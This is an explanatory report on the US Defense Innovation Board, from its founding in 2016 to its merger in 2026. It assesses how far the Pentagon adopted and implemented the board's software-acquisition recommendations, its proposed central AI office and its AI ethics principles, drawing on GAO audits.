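# The Defense Innovation Board's influence and track record

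## What the Defense Innovation Board was and how its influence is judged

The Defense Innovation Board was a panel of technology executives, academics and former officials that advised the US secretary of defense on technology and management. Ash Carter, the last defense secretary under Barack Obama, created it in 2016 to bring working methods from Silicon Valley into the Pentagon. The board wrote a long study of how the military buys software, called for a central office for artificial intelligence (AI) and drafted ethics principles for military AI. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the board would merge with an older panel. The board could not order the department to act, so its influence has to be judged largely by what other people did with its advice.

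### Founding and membership

Carter announced the board, originally called the Defense Innovation Advisory Board, on 2 March 2016. The department already had a Defense Business Board to pass on good business practice from private companies, and Carter wanted the equivalent for innovation. According to CHIPS's *DoD Announces Plans to Establish a Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), a Navy website's copy of the Pentagon release, members were to advise on technology firms' everyday practices, such as rapid prototyping and using data to make business decisions, and look for quick solutions to organizational and cultural problems. They were not to discuss military operations or strategy. That limit had loosened by July 2017, when, according to the board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017), members described their part in the National Defense Strategy and their ideas for war games.

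Eric Schmidt chaired the board. He was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and had been Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 (Reisinger, 2016, *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt Will School Pentagon on Innovation*). Schmidt and Carter chose the other members together. They planned for up to 12 people, but by late July they had a list of 15 (CHIPS, 2016, *Secretary Carter Names Additional Members of Defense Innovation Advisory Board*).

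The best-known members came from technology companies and included Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Marne Levine of Instagram. Members from universities and research institutes included the organizational psychologist Adam Grant, the engineer Richard Murray, the geneticist Eric Lander and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Some of the 15 were less clearly outsiders than others. Sunstein had run the White House office that reviews regulations, Jennifer Pahlka had been the government's deputy chief technology officer, and William McRaven, a retired admiral, had led US Special Operations Command until 2014.

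### What an advisory committee can do

The Defense Innovation Board was legally a federal advisory committee, a type of outside panel regulated under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Such a committee studies a question, votes on recommendations and gives them to the agency, which need not follow them. The board advised the secretary of defense and other senior leaders. Its executive director, Joshua Marcuse, reminded the audience at the July 2017 session that the board could recommend but not implement.

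Blank, Shah and Felter (2021) wrote in *Pentagon Advisory Boards Need to Offer 10X Ideas, Not 10% Ones* that advisers cannot hire, fire or give orders, but that a board with the right members and support from the top could still have "tremendous impact". Steve Blank had briefly served on a Pentagon board, and Raj Shah had run the Defense Innovation Unit, a separate office that buys commercial technology.

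The 1972 act also requires agencies to announce committee meetings in advance and admit the public unless an exemption applies, such as the one for classified material. The Defense Innovation Board held public sessions about once a quarter. At the July 2017 session in California, which drew 113 people, the members voted to approve a recommendation on data.

A secretary of defense created the board, so later secretaries could dismiss its members or close it, and they did both.

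### How the founders expected advice to work

The founders don't seem to have drawn up a formal model of how advice would lead to change, but what Schmidt and his colleagues told the July 2017 meeting clearly shows their reasoning, which has four steps.

1. Outsiders go and see how the department works. Schmidt listed fourteen commands and offices that the board had visited, among them the National Security Agency, the Marines at Camp Pendleton and the Pentagon comptroller. In Qatar, members had found Air Force staff planning the flights of refuelling tankers with the help of a whiteboard.
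2. They name the gap between what they have seen and commercial practice. Schmidt spoke of "a large gap between Silicon Valley thinking" and the way the department made decisions and bought things.
3. They persuade the secretary. Schmidt described the board's core mission as recommending how to close the gap, and it was the secretary and the people around him who received the recommendations.
4. The bureaucracy follows. Walter Isaacson, the biographer who then headed the Aspen Institute, argued that a change of culture had to begin with a purposeful effort by the department's most senior leaders.

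The fourth step matters most, as the board's members recognized. Isaacson told the meeting that all the board's recommendations were technically feasible but that none would work without a dramatic change of culture. He did not think leaders could bring that about alone, so he also wanted support from below, through a network and fellowships for innovators. He warned that middle managers often stifled new ideas. The members therefore did not expect the department to follow their advice merely because a secretary had agreed with it. Later critics went further and questioned whether outside advisers could produce such a change at all.

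### From 2016 to 2025

The board presented eleven interim recommendations at its first public meeting, on 5 October 2016, including a chief innovation officer for the department, a career track for computer scientists and an institute for AI. Carter left office the following January, and James Mattis, his successor under Donald Trump, inherited the board and its advice. The board's best-known work came in 2019, with the software study in May and the proposed AI ethics principles in October.

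Schmidt stepped down as chair in September 2020. *Former Google chief Schmidt departs as head of Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board* (Doubleday, 2020) reported that Mark Sirangelo, a former executive of the aerospace company Sierra Nevada, announced the change at a virtual meeting on September 15 and succeeded him.

Sirangelo's short tenure ended around the start of February 2021, when Lloyd Austin, Joe Biden's new defense secretary, dismissed the members of the Pentagon's advisory boards and suspended the boards' work pending a review. Blank and colleagues put the number of boards at more than 40, so the order was hardly a judgment on the Defense Innovation Board in particular. They had just singled out its software study as an exception, because the boards were mostly asked for small improvements.

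The board came back in 2022 under Michael Bloomberg, the media billionaire and former mayor of New York. In January 2025, days before Trump's second inauguration, it called for a bigger budget and more infrastructure for the Defense Innovation Unit (Albon, 2025, *Trump's Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*).

That March the Pentagon began a 45-day review of its advisory committees and paused most of their work. On 23 April Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, ended the members' service in a memo, *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (Department of Defense, 2025), though his deputy could retain individuals on national security grounds. The memo did not name the boards, but *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (Maher, 2025) explained that the order applied to every panel except those whose members the president or Congress had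 appointed, a description that fits the Defense Innovation Board.

The board had gone through two general dismissals in a little over four years, each within months of a change of administration. This is a serious handicap for a body that works by winning a secretary's confidence. Even Carter, who originally wanted the advice, left office less than four months after receiving the first recommendations.

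### The merger and the successor board

On 29 January 2026 Hegseth approved the merger of the board with the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's scientific advisory panel since 1956. The department, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025, presented the merger as a way to end duplication. In *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), it criticized "indecisive overlapping groups that delay results" and promised speed and clarity. In a later release on appointments, it said one board would replace competing recommendations with fast, coherent guidance. That release gave no example of conflicting advice and no assessment of what either old board had achieved.

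The Defense Innovation Board's successor, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, does have a charter. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) announced the new board and the coming termination of the two old ones on 19 February, and the department filed the charter on 25 February. The Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026) allows up to 40 members. They report to the secretary or deputy secretary through the under secretary for research and engineering, who "may act" on their advice. Members work on specific written tasks, take no part in individual purchases and are unpaid apart from travel expenses. The charter lapses after two years unless the department renews it. A permanent subcommittee on innovation takes over much of the Defense Innovation Board's remit, including the study of commercial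 practice in management and personnel.

The membership leans more towards the military than that of Carter's board. Eight of the 33 people the Department of War named are listed with a retired officer's rank. McRaven was the only retired officer among the 15 members in 2016.

It was unclear at first whether the new board would meet in public, as the Defense Innovation Board had but the Defense Science Board had not. A Pentagon spokesperson did not respond when Defense One asked about this in February 2026 (*New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*). Notices since then suggest that the board will meet in private. Two in the Federal Register, both titled *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), announced closed meetings in Huntsville, Alabama, from 12 to 14 May and in Arlington, Virginia,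 from 14 to 16 July. The department gave classified material as the reason both times.

Both meetings were about whether to designate a missile test site and an Army garrison on Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific, as part of the department's major test ranges. Congress ordered that study and, according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Current Efforts*, another on how the department should organize software delivery. The July agenda included a vote on the finished Kwajalein study, but the board does not appear to have published any advice so far. If it keeps working this way, its influence will be harder to trace than that of the panel it replaced, which left minutes of what its members said and voted for.

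### Adoption, implementation and outcome

People who call the board influential may be referring to adoption, implementation or outcomes. Adoption means that leaders accept a piece of advice, usually in a memo or a new policy. Implementation means that the department carries out the advice by writing the rules, opening the office or moving the money and people. An outcome is a resulting change in performance, such as software reaching troops sooner. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A secretary can sign a policy that no program manager uses, and program managers can adopt a new procedure that is no faster than the old one.

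Much of the praise for the board concerns the adoption of its advice. Defense One credited it with recommendations on cloud computing and AI ethics "that the Pentagon later adopted", which leaves open what the department did after adopting them. Marcuse's progress report in July 2017 often described steps that came before adoption. Mattis had passed the proposal for a chief innovation officer to his deputy, and on other subjects leaders had asked the board for more detail or begun their own studies.

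At the same meeting, Isaacson proposed a stricter test based on figures for regulatory waivers, policy changes, the speed of decisions, hiring, retention and procurement. A count of waivers shows only that officials are using a new freedom, whereas faster procurement would be an outcome. The Pentagon's 2025 review made a similar distinction by requiring each committee's sponsor to report on the implementation of recommendations and, separately, to explain in one page how the committee's advice had benefited the department and the country.

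### The attribution problem

Even when a reform the board recommended clearly helps, it can be hard to tell who caused it, because members of Congress, officials or earlier panels may also have pushed for it. Suppose a panel urges the Pentagon to let bases order spare parts online, and the Pentagon does so a year later. Suppose also that a Senate committee had already put the idea into a bill, and a Navy supply office had begun testing it before the panel first met. The panel may have been decisive, sped up the decision by a few months or made no difference, and the dates are consistent with all three.

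Officials who already want a reform can also use a board, by asking it to study the reform and then citing its report. Blank and colleagues treated this kind of help as part of a board's job. They would have reserved a sixth of the seats for eminent outsiders who could provide "top cover", and another sixth for rebels within the department who had struggled to get a hearing. A board that worked this way could be very influential even if none of the ideas it recommended were its own.

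The board could also influence the Pentagon without making a recommendation. Marcuse said in 2017 that members of the board's teams sat on the steering group of a Pentagon AI project, where they could give quick advice during the work.

No document can show what the department would have done without the board, but an order or law that cites the board's advice is better evidence of influence than a reform that merely came later. So is a policy that repeats the board's wording or an unusual detail of its proposal. A bill or pilot project that predates the advice is evidence against the board's influence.

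## Software buying: the recommendations that auditors scored

The board's advice on software is the easiest to trace from proposal to result, because Congress ordered both the study and a later audit of the Pentagon's response. Section 872 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018 required the secretary of defense to have the board study how to streamline the rules for developing and buying software. The board was to review regulations, organization and current programs, and make "specific and detailed recommendations", including proposals for new laws.

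### What the board found and proposed

Six members led the work, which took about eighteen months. *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019) concluded that the department's approach to software was broken because it took too long, cost too much and put troops at risk by delaying tools they needed.

McQuade and colleagues blamed the Pentagon's software problems on methods inherited from hardware. In a typical project, officials spent years writing requirements, took bids and picked a contractor, which then had to deliver everything on the original list. By the time the software reached its users, their needs and enemy tactics had often changed. Commercial firms tend to release a small working version early and improve it as users respond. McQuade and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to get a first version to users within six months and improve it every three months. They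 called speed the most important measure for managing software, so a fair test of their recommendations' outcome is whether software now reaches users sooner.

A few parts of the department already worked this way, including Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit. McQuade and colleagues considered them exceptions that took enormous effort to start and sustain.

The study contains 26 recommendations. Ten were for immediate action, and the other 16 were to follow once the first ten were solidly under way. Some of the later ones were more radical, including one for a new way of managing software programs that would replace the Pentagon's processes for setting requirements and budgets, along with its procurement regulation. McQuade and colleagues attached a draft plan to every recommendation and template legislation to some.

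The board doubted that another report would change much by itself. *Software Is Never Done*, its 2019 study, reviews 37 years of reports on military software and says that a 1987 Defense Science Board study had "pretty much said it all". The first of its frequently asked questions is whether all of this had been recommended before, and the answer is yes. The board hoped that two years of discussion with Congress, officials and contractors would achieve what the earlier reports had not. Its ambitious timetable called for reform at scale in fiscal 2021 and, by fiscal 2022, the conditions for every software project to switch to the new methods by choice.

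In response to the study, Ellen Lord, then the under secretary for acquisition, said that officials were starting to recognize how buying software differed from buying hardware, ExecutiveGov reported. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the department hoped to try some of the recommendations in fiscal 2020 and apply them across the department through the following year's defense act.

### How GAO scored the advice

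In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, Congress told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies on its behalf, to check what had happened to the Defense Innovation Board's software recommendations. The audit also covered seven software recommendations that the Defense Science Board made in February 2018.

GAO's *Software Acquisition* (April 2023) rated four of the board's ten primary recommendations "fully or substantially implemented", meaning that the Defense Department had addressed most or all of each one. The auditors used "partially implemented" if the department had addressed "some, but not most" of a recommendation. They read the department's policies, guidance, strategies and reports to Congress, and interviewed officials from the secretary's office, the Joint Staff and the military departments. Several analysts then compared this evidence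 with each recommendation and settled their disagreements in discussion.

| The board's primary recommendation | GAO's score, April 2023 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A separate buying pathway for software | Full or substantial | The department issued the rules in October 2020 |
| A single budget category for software | Full or substantial | Congress set up a pilot with eight programs |
| Security as a first concern | Full or substantial | New policies and guidance |
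| Training for leaders and program managers | Full or substantial | New courses and a training strategy |
| Desired features in place of rigid requirements | Partial | New policy largely limited to pathway programs |
| Shared digital infrastructure | Partial | 29 software factories, but no department-wide system |
| Automated testing | Partial | New policy largely limited to pathway programs |
| Mutual acceptance of security approvals | Partial | Some guidance still missing |
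| Access to source code | Partial | New policy limited to pathway programs |
| Software development units in each service | Partial | No separate career track for developers |

GAO rated all seven of the Defense Science Board's recommendations as partially implemented, which brought the totals to four implemented and 13 partially implemented. GAO summarized this by saying the department had "at least partially" implemented all 17. Defense One's *Pentagon Lags on Software-Buying Reforms, GAO says* reported from the same scores that most of the recommendations remained unimplemented. GAO's summary included work the department had only begun, while Defense One counted only full implementation.

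The scores mostly reflect whether the department had written policies, issued guidance or set up programs, and provide little information about daily practice. On security, for example, the department earned the higher score for its policies, although GAO added that success would depend on how programs carried them out. The scores also depend on how a board presents its advice. GAO listed at least three separate actions under each of the Defense Science Board's recommendations, but summarized each of the Defense Innovation Board's in a single sentence. Completing most of a long list is harder, so the gap between the two boards' scores isn't good evidence that the Pentagon preferred one board to the other.

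GAO did not score the 16 secondary recommendations, but printed the department's own account that work on all of them was in progress. Some of the actions the department cited were far smaller than the changes recommended. For example, in response to the proposal to replace the requirements, budgeting and procurement systems for software, the department reported that the Joint Staff had updated its requirements manual and a related instruction.

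### The software pathway

The software acquisition pathway is a set of buying rules for software delivered in frequent small releases. A program first writes a fairly short statement of the capability it needs instead of a detailed requirements document. Small teams of users, testers, developers and security specialists then build the software in rounds. Programs bypass the Joint Staff's usual requirements process. Within a year of first committing development money, they have to show that the software can work in operations. They also track speed and quality.

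There is strong evidence that the board influenced the software acquisition pathway. Its study included template legislation for a pathway, and Congress ordered one later in 2019, in section 800 of the next defense authorization act. The Defense Science Board's seven recommendations had not included a pathway, so the Innovation Board was not simply repeating the older panel's idea. O'Hearn, Smith and Creel (2026), in *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness*, traced the rules from the board's study through a series of pilot programs. They work at the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-funded research center that helped design those pilots, so they are well informed but not neutral.

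The reform also had sources outside the board. Congress had asked for the study, and the template legislation responded to an even earlier provision, in the 2016 defense act. GAO traced the pathway's user feedback requirements to its own 2019 recommendations. Lawmakers already wanted the reform, and the board probably supplied much of its content.

Implementation was slower. By March 2023, 49 programs used the pathway. A year later, Defense Acquisition University's official list, *SWP Programs*, had 74. The most recent total appears to be 82, reported by the technology site DevX around March 2025. Most of the programs named in the 2024 list are for command and control, cyber operations, training or administration.

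The pathway was optional, and in June 2022 GAO found that nearly all of the costliest weapon programs were using other routes, though many were developing large amounts of software. Three of the six recommendations scored as partial, on requirements, automated testing and source code, got that score largely because the new policies did not cover programs outside the pathway.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to change this on 6 March 2025 with a memo directing the whole department to adopt the pathway as the "preferred" route for software in business and weapon systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meeting the Software Challenge* noted that the pathway had been voluntary until then and that few programs used it. It was not entirely clear how much choice remained. Lopez and Shinego's article for the Pentagon's news service, *Modern Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery, Boost Warfighter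 Lethality*, described the memo as "mandating" the pathway. Defense Acquisition University's *SW Lethality Directive FAQs* (2025), official guidance from that August, likewise stated that software development for business and weapon systems "will be conducted" on it.

The directive had affected few major weapon programs by the following year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, reported that the department had struggled to fully carry out its existing reforms aimed at speed. Three of the programs GAO reviewed used the software pathway, up from none a year earlier. Another 48 used modern development methods outside the pathway. Those programs may be getting some of the benefits, but GAO warned that the requirements processes on other routes generally don't suit software built in rounds, which can make oversight less effective.

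Joining the pathway does not guarantee a change of practice either. O'Hearn, Smith and Creel identified five common difficulties among programs adopting it:

- Teams begin without enough preparation for the new way of working.
- Some copy the old, overly detailed requirements document into the template for the new short statement, while others leave out information that designers need.
- Agreements with users often involve people too far from the daily work.
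- Program managers learn of delays and cost overruns too late to act.
- Teams misjudge what a first usable release should contain.

A program can count towards implementation while keeping much of the rigidity that the board wanted to remove, as the copied requirements show. Program offices also have fewer people to learn the new methods. Of the 48 weapon programs that GAO assessed against leading practices in 2026, 37 reported staff reductions.

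### The single budget category

Congress usually funds research and development, procurement, and operations and maintenance separately. That division suits ships and aircraft better than software, which developers keep changing after release. A team that fixes a bug and adds a feature in the same week may have to determine which category of funding pays for each task. The board therefore proposed a new category that would fund all of this work as a single budget item.

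In December 2020, Congress established a pilot that let eight programs also use research and development money to buy and maintain software. Pentagon officials designed the pilot, and GAO described it as based on the board's recommendation, which is good evidence that the board's advice was adopted.

By May 2022 lawmakers had not approved the department's recent requests to add programs to the pilot. In a statement accompanying the 2023 appropriations act, they encouraged the secretary to stop proposing new ones until the department showed that it could collect data on any improvement in performance. Officials told GAO that the pilot was demonstrating greater flexibility and speed, but GAO's report contains no figures to support this.

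The board had asked for a new budget category, but in 2023 the department had only a pilot, a temporary exception for eight programs. GAO still scored the recommendation as fully or substantially implemented. The score is generous by that standard, but GAO noted that only Congress could make the pilot permanent, and it seems to have given the department credit for doing its own part.

The pilot's later history is hard to trace. HigherGov's *Acquisition Visibility*, a page in a commercial database of government spending, lists a "Software Pilot Program" budget line that received about $16 million in 2021 and about $18 million in 2025, so at least part of the pilot seems to have survived for five years. There is no sign that it has become the permanent category the board wanted.

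### Software factories and the missing career track

A software factory is a set of shared tools and processes, usually cloud-based, that teams use to write, test and release software. The department had 29 of them by August 2022, and GAO counted them as progress on two of the board's recommendations. The board can't take credit for all 29. Its study praised an existing factory, Kessel Run, as a success, and the Defense Science Board had recommended factories in 2018.

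The factories had not become a common system either. In February 2022, the department set a goal of joining them into a department-wide network. *DOD Strives To Revolutionize Software Acquisition*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, lists the same goal among the department's plans for fiscal 2025 and 2026. In GAO's 2026 review, fewer than half of the weapon programs using modern methods reported using a factory.

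The board also proposed making software development a high-priority career track with its own recruitment, promotion and pay. McQuade and colleagues argued that the military moved skilled developers to other jobs when their assignments ended, and that the civil service rewarded time served over talent. GAO found in 2023 that the software factories had neither a separate career track nor the commercial recruiting practices the board wanted.

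In a training plan that cited the board's study, the Department of Defense (2020) acknowledged that knowledge of modern software methods was "in short supply" in its acquisition training and management programs. It responded with courses, which earned the higher score. But it had no reliable way to identify its own software workers, who were spread across many job categories. In January 2024 it began assigning them codes based on their work. That August it told GAO that it would not use the results to write a separate software workforce plan, because its 2023 plan for cyber staff already covered those workers.

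A smaller measure, a small cadre of software experts to help programs, has moved further. The Defense Science Board had proposed it, and Congress required it in the 2022 defense act. In January 2026 the department said it was formally establishing the cadre and expected to finish its founding memo, charter and strategy by September. The cadre is useful to program offices, but it doesn't give ordinary military programmers a career path.

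The pathway and the career track probably had different outcomes because different people had to act. The under secretary's office could write new buying rules once Congress had ordered them, but a career track would have required each service and the department's personnel officials to change how they hire, promote and pay people.

### The Pentagon's reply

Officials gave GAO several reasons for not following some of the advice. They said the department had no duty to follow it, since both boards were advisory, and that it had met the intent of the recommendations. They also said that some of the recommended actions were impractical, and that some of the Defense Innovation Board's recommendations might become outdated as technology changed. They had chosen to encourage modern methods rather than require them, partly because older programs were less able to automate security and testing.

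The legal point is correct for the Defense Innovation Board but weaker for the Defense Science Board, because Congress told the department in the 2019 defense act to begin carrying out the Science Board's software advice within 18 months or explain why not. The claim of impracticality is reasonable for the officials' main example, a Defense Science Board recommendation to make contractors change their methods under many existing contracts. GAO's report gives no comparable explanation for the missing career track. The worry about outdated advice is also partly justified, though the advice becomes more outdated the longer the department waits.

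It is harder to judge whether the department met the board's intent of faster delivery, because the department was only beginning to measure its progress on software. In the plan it published in March 2023, the department included current and proposed metrics for some tasks but noted that others still needed them.

### Whether software arrives faster

GAO made seven recommendations of its own in *Software Acquisition* (2023), mostly about planning and measurement. The report's web page, with notes up to January 2026, lists two as closed because the department published implementation plans for its two software strategies. Five remain open, including those on performance measures, data collection and workforce planning. The notes do not update GAO's scores for the board's recommendations.

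The Defense Department told GAO in August 2024 that it had developed metrics for its main software plan and briefed the deputy secretary on the results every month. GAO asked for documents showing how officials collected the data and was still waiting for them as of its last update. No published figure appears to show whether military software now reaches users sooner than in 2019.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reported GAO's finding that the average time to deliver a capability in major weapon programs had risen again that year. This discouraging figure is the nearest available, but it includes delays to engines, hulls and missiles, so it cannot show whether the pathway has made software delivery any faster.

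## The AI center and the AI ethics principles

Carter accepted the board's proposal for a central AI organization in October 2016, the month he received it. The text the Defense Innovation Board (2017) approved the following January called for a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" to advance applied research in AI and machine learning. It would coordinate research across the department, keep in touch with company and university laboratories, and teach officials what the technology meant for defense. The board compared it to the institutions that had given the United States its lead in nuclear weapons.

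### What the Pentagon built

On 27 June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). According to the law firm Covington (2018), the JAIC's main goal was to speed up the delivery of AI tools, extend their use across the department and coordinate its AI work. The board had described a different purpose. Research stayed largely with Mike Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had no clear role in the new center. The JAIC reported to Dana Deasy, the chief information officer.

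The JAIC's coordinating role was closer to the board's proposal. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* reported that the military services and agencies had to coordinate with Deasy on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year, but kept control of smaller ones. The center was also to set common standards, share data and tools, and work with companies, academics and allies. Bob Work, a former deputy secretary, called its first budget "quite modest", although Futurism reported a Pentagon estimate of $1.7 billion over six years.

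The JAIC looks more like the proposal as Schmidt described it two months before the order. In his *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2018) to a House committee, given in a personal capacity, he said the board had proposed a center that would coordinate AI work and supply expertise while the services ran their own projects. It would adapt commercial technology to operational problems and leave the research laboratories alone. The 2016 text had put research first. Either the board's thinking had changed, or Schmidt was describing a plan that officials had already formed. Griffin was discussing the center publicly that week. Defense News reported that he counted 592 projects involving some form of AI and did not think all of them belonged in the center.

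### The board's claim to credit

When Work welcomed the JAIC, he recalled that the board had recommended an AI center "nearly a year and a half ago" and said he wished it had not taken so long. GovAI's *JAIC*, a summary from an AI policy research group, also presented the center as the result of the board's idea. Work's remark is good evidence that the board made the proposal early. The delay makes it less likely that the advice was decisive, because a secretary had accepted it twenty months before the order.

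Project Maven probably did more to shape the center. Work founded Maven at the department in 2017 to identify objects in surveillance video and images. Schmidt called it the department's most successful effort to deliver AI so far. Patrick Shanahan's order named Maven the JAIC's first major initiative, and the JAIC's first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (no relation), came directly from running it. He called Maven the department's "pathfinder project" in his Senate testimony (Shanahan, 2019).

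Congress played a smaller part in creating the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) than in the software reforms. Section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 ordered the official coordinating the department's AI work to conduct a study, but it became law in August 2018, after the JAIC had been established. The board can fairly claim to have called for a central AI office before the department had one, but it has a much weaker claim to the office's design.

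### How the center performed

The best early assessment is *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. It drew on 68 interviews with federal officials and 34 with people in industry and universities. It concluded that the department had failed to give the JAIC the visibility, authority and resources it needed, which made it "exceedingly difficult" for the center to succeed. The department's AI strategy also lacked baselines and metrics, so nobody could properly measure progress.

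The JAIC sponsored the study and stood to benefit from the finding that it needed more power. But Work, who was outside the department, reached a similar view. FedScoop reported that he wanted the center to have stronger authority over all the department's AI projects, which he thought were too scattered to produce results quickly. By both accounts, the department had created a weak organization, although the board had asked for a well-resourced one.

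In 2022 the department replaced the JAIC with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, describes how the CDAO's reporting line changed. The office first reported to the deputy secretary, as the JAIC had in its last year, after Congress moved it out from under the chief information officer in the fiscal 2021 defense authorization act. In August 2025 the department made the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering, whom the 2018 order had largely left out.

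GAO's earlier audits found some improvement in planning. According to MeriTalk, GAO found in 2022 that the department's AI strategy and related plans did not fully describe resources, investments and risks. The CDAO issued a new strategy in November 2023 and a process for reviewing it every year, which GAO accepted as meeting the intent of one of its recommendations. Progress on staffing was slower. The department planned to identify its AI workers by September 2026 but told GAO that it needed more money to fully carry out the staffing recommendation.

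By November 2026 the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. The department said existing programs would continue. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the office's redesigned website named only its two top officials and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven's current software platform.

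The department has kept a central AI office, as the board recommended, through two changes of name and two changes of administration. The office's effect is harder to establish. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and that the real total was probably higher. That figure can't be compared with Griffin's 592 projects, and neither count measures whether a central office has helped troops get better tools.

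### The five ethics principles

HSToday reported that department officials used a public meeting of the board in July 2018 to ask for help drawing up ethical and safety principles for military AI by the end of the year. The officials had obvious reasons to want them. Google was withdrawing from Project Maven after employees objected that the military could use its technology to target drone strikes, and the order creating the JAIC had already promised a "strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety". Since the department had already decided to have principles, any influence the board had would be on their content.

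The board took until October 2019 to propose its AI ethics principles. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted an edited version on 21 February 2020, less than four months later.

| Principle | What the department adopted | Main change to the board's text |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | Dropped responsibility for "outcomes" |
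| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Replaced "avoid" with "minimize" and dropped a reference to harming people |
| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit | Replaced "technical experts" with "relevant personnel" |
| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life | Replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness" |
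| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can disengage or shut down those that misbehave | Dropped references to "escalatory" behavior and to "human or automated" shutdown |

Some edits gave the department more latitude. A duty to minimize bias allows some bias to remain, and personnel who are responsible for using a system may not be responsible for all the consequences. But the department kept all five headings and most of the wording. This is much stronger evidence of the board's influence than anything in the history of the JAIC.

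The principles also outlasted the administration that adopted them. Joe Biden's deputy defense secretary reaffirmed them in May 2021. In 2023 the United States promoted an international declaration on the military use of AI. In a Pentagon article, Sasha Baker, then the department's senior policy official, said the declaration built on the department's AI principles and its policies on autonomous weapons. A 2025 Department of Defense instruction on public affairs repeated the first principle almost word for word and cited Esper's memo.

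### What happened after adoption

The 2021 memo set six priority areas, called tenets, for putting the principles into practice under the name "Responsible AI". A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to offices. The CDAO was to provide guidance and tools, but the services and agencies had to carry out most of the work, starting by appointing officials to lead it.

Four years later, in April 2026, CDAO records listed 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort as incomplete, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), a summary of GAO's October audit. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the CDAO division in charge had filled only three of its ten authorized posts that February. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a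 reorganization.

The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), another summary of the audit, during the gap officials from four parts of the department ran into problems that the council could have helped with. The council still had no charter, and GAO warned that it might stop meeting again.

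GAO also surveyed ten services, agencies and commands about one use of AI each. All ten had taken at least one step on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. The answers about the systems themselves were less reassuring:

- Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use.
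- Four said that their offices had not identified the operational risks.

Some respondents also lacked the means to comply. The Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that it could not learn enough about the data and algorithms in contractors' proprietary models. The Air Force's complaint concerns a central part of the traceable principle, because the department cannot audit information that suppliers withhold.

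Ten cases cannot represent the whole department, and GAO relied on what officials reported about their systems. But GAO collected the answers between June and August 2025, before the department issued its current AI strategy, so the strategy cannot explain the gaps. The department was much quicker to adopt the principles than to apply them, as it was with the board's software advice, where GAO gave six of ten recommendations only partial credit.

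### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, less than three weeks before he approved the board's merger, Hegseth issued a new strategy that aims to speed up the use of AI throughout the military (Department of War, 2026). Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the strategy leaves out the ethics principles altogether.

The strategy does mention "Responsible AI", but gives the term a different meaning. A section promising "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" tells the department not to use models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, or models whose suppliers' usage policies could limit lawful military applications. Hegseth ordered the under secretary for acquisition to add standard "any lawful use" language to AI contracts within 180 days. R Street Institute's *Tech leader*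 quotes the order.

In a speech three days later, Hegseth came closest to rejecting one of the principles outright. "Gone are the days of equitable AI", he said, according to Techdatorom (2026), and he linked the idea to diversity programs and social justice. The equitable principle is narrower and concerns unintended bias, which could include a targeting system that mistakes one group of people for another.

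There is no sign that Hegseth or anyone else has formally rescinded the principles. GAO's audit, published nine months after the strategy, still defines Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them, and the department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. But the strategy directed the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with it, so a revision may follow. For now, the principles seem to be formally in force but largely ignored by the department's leaders.

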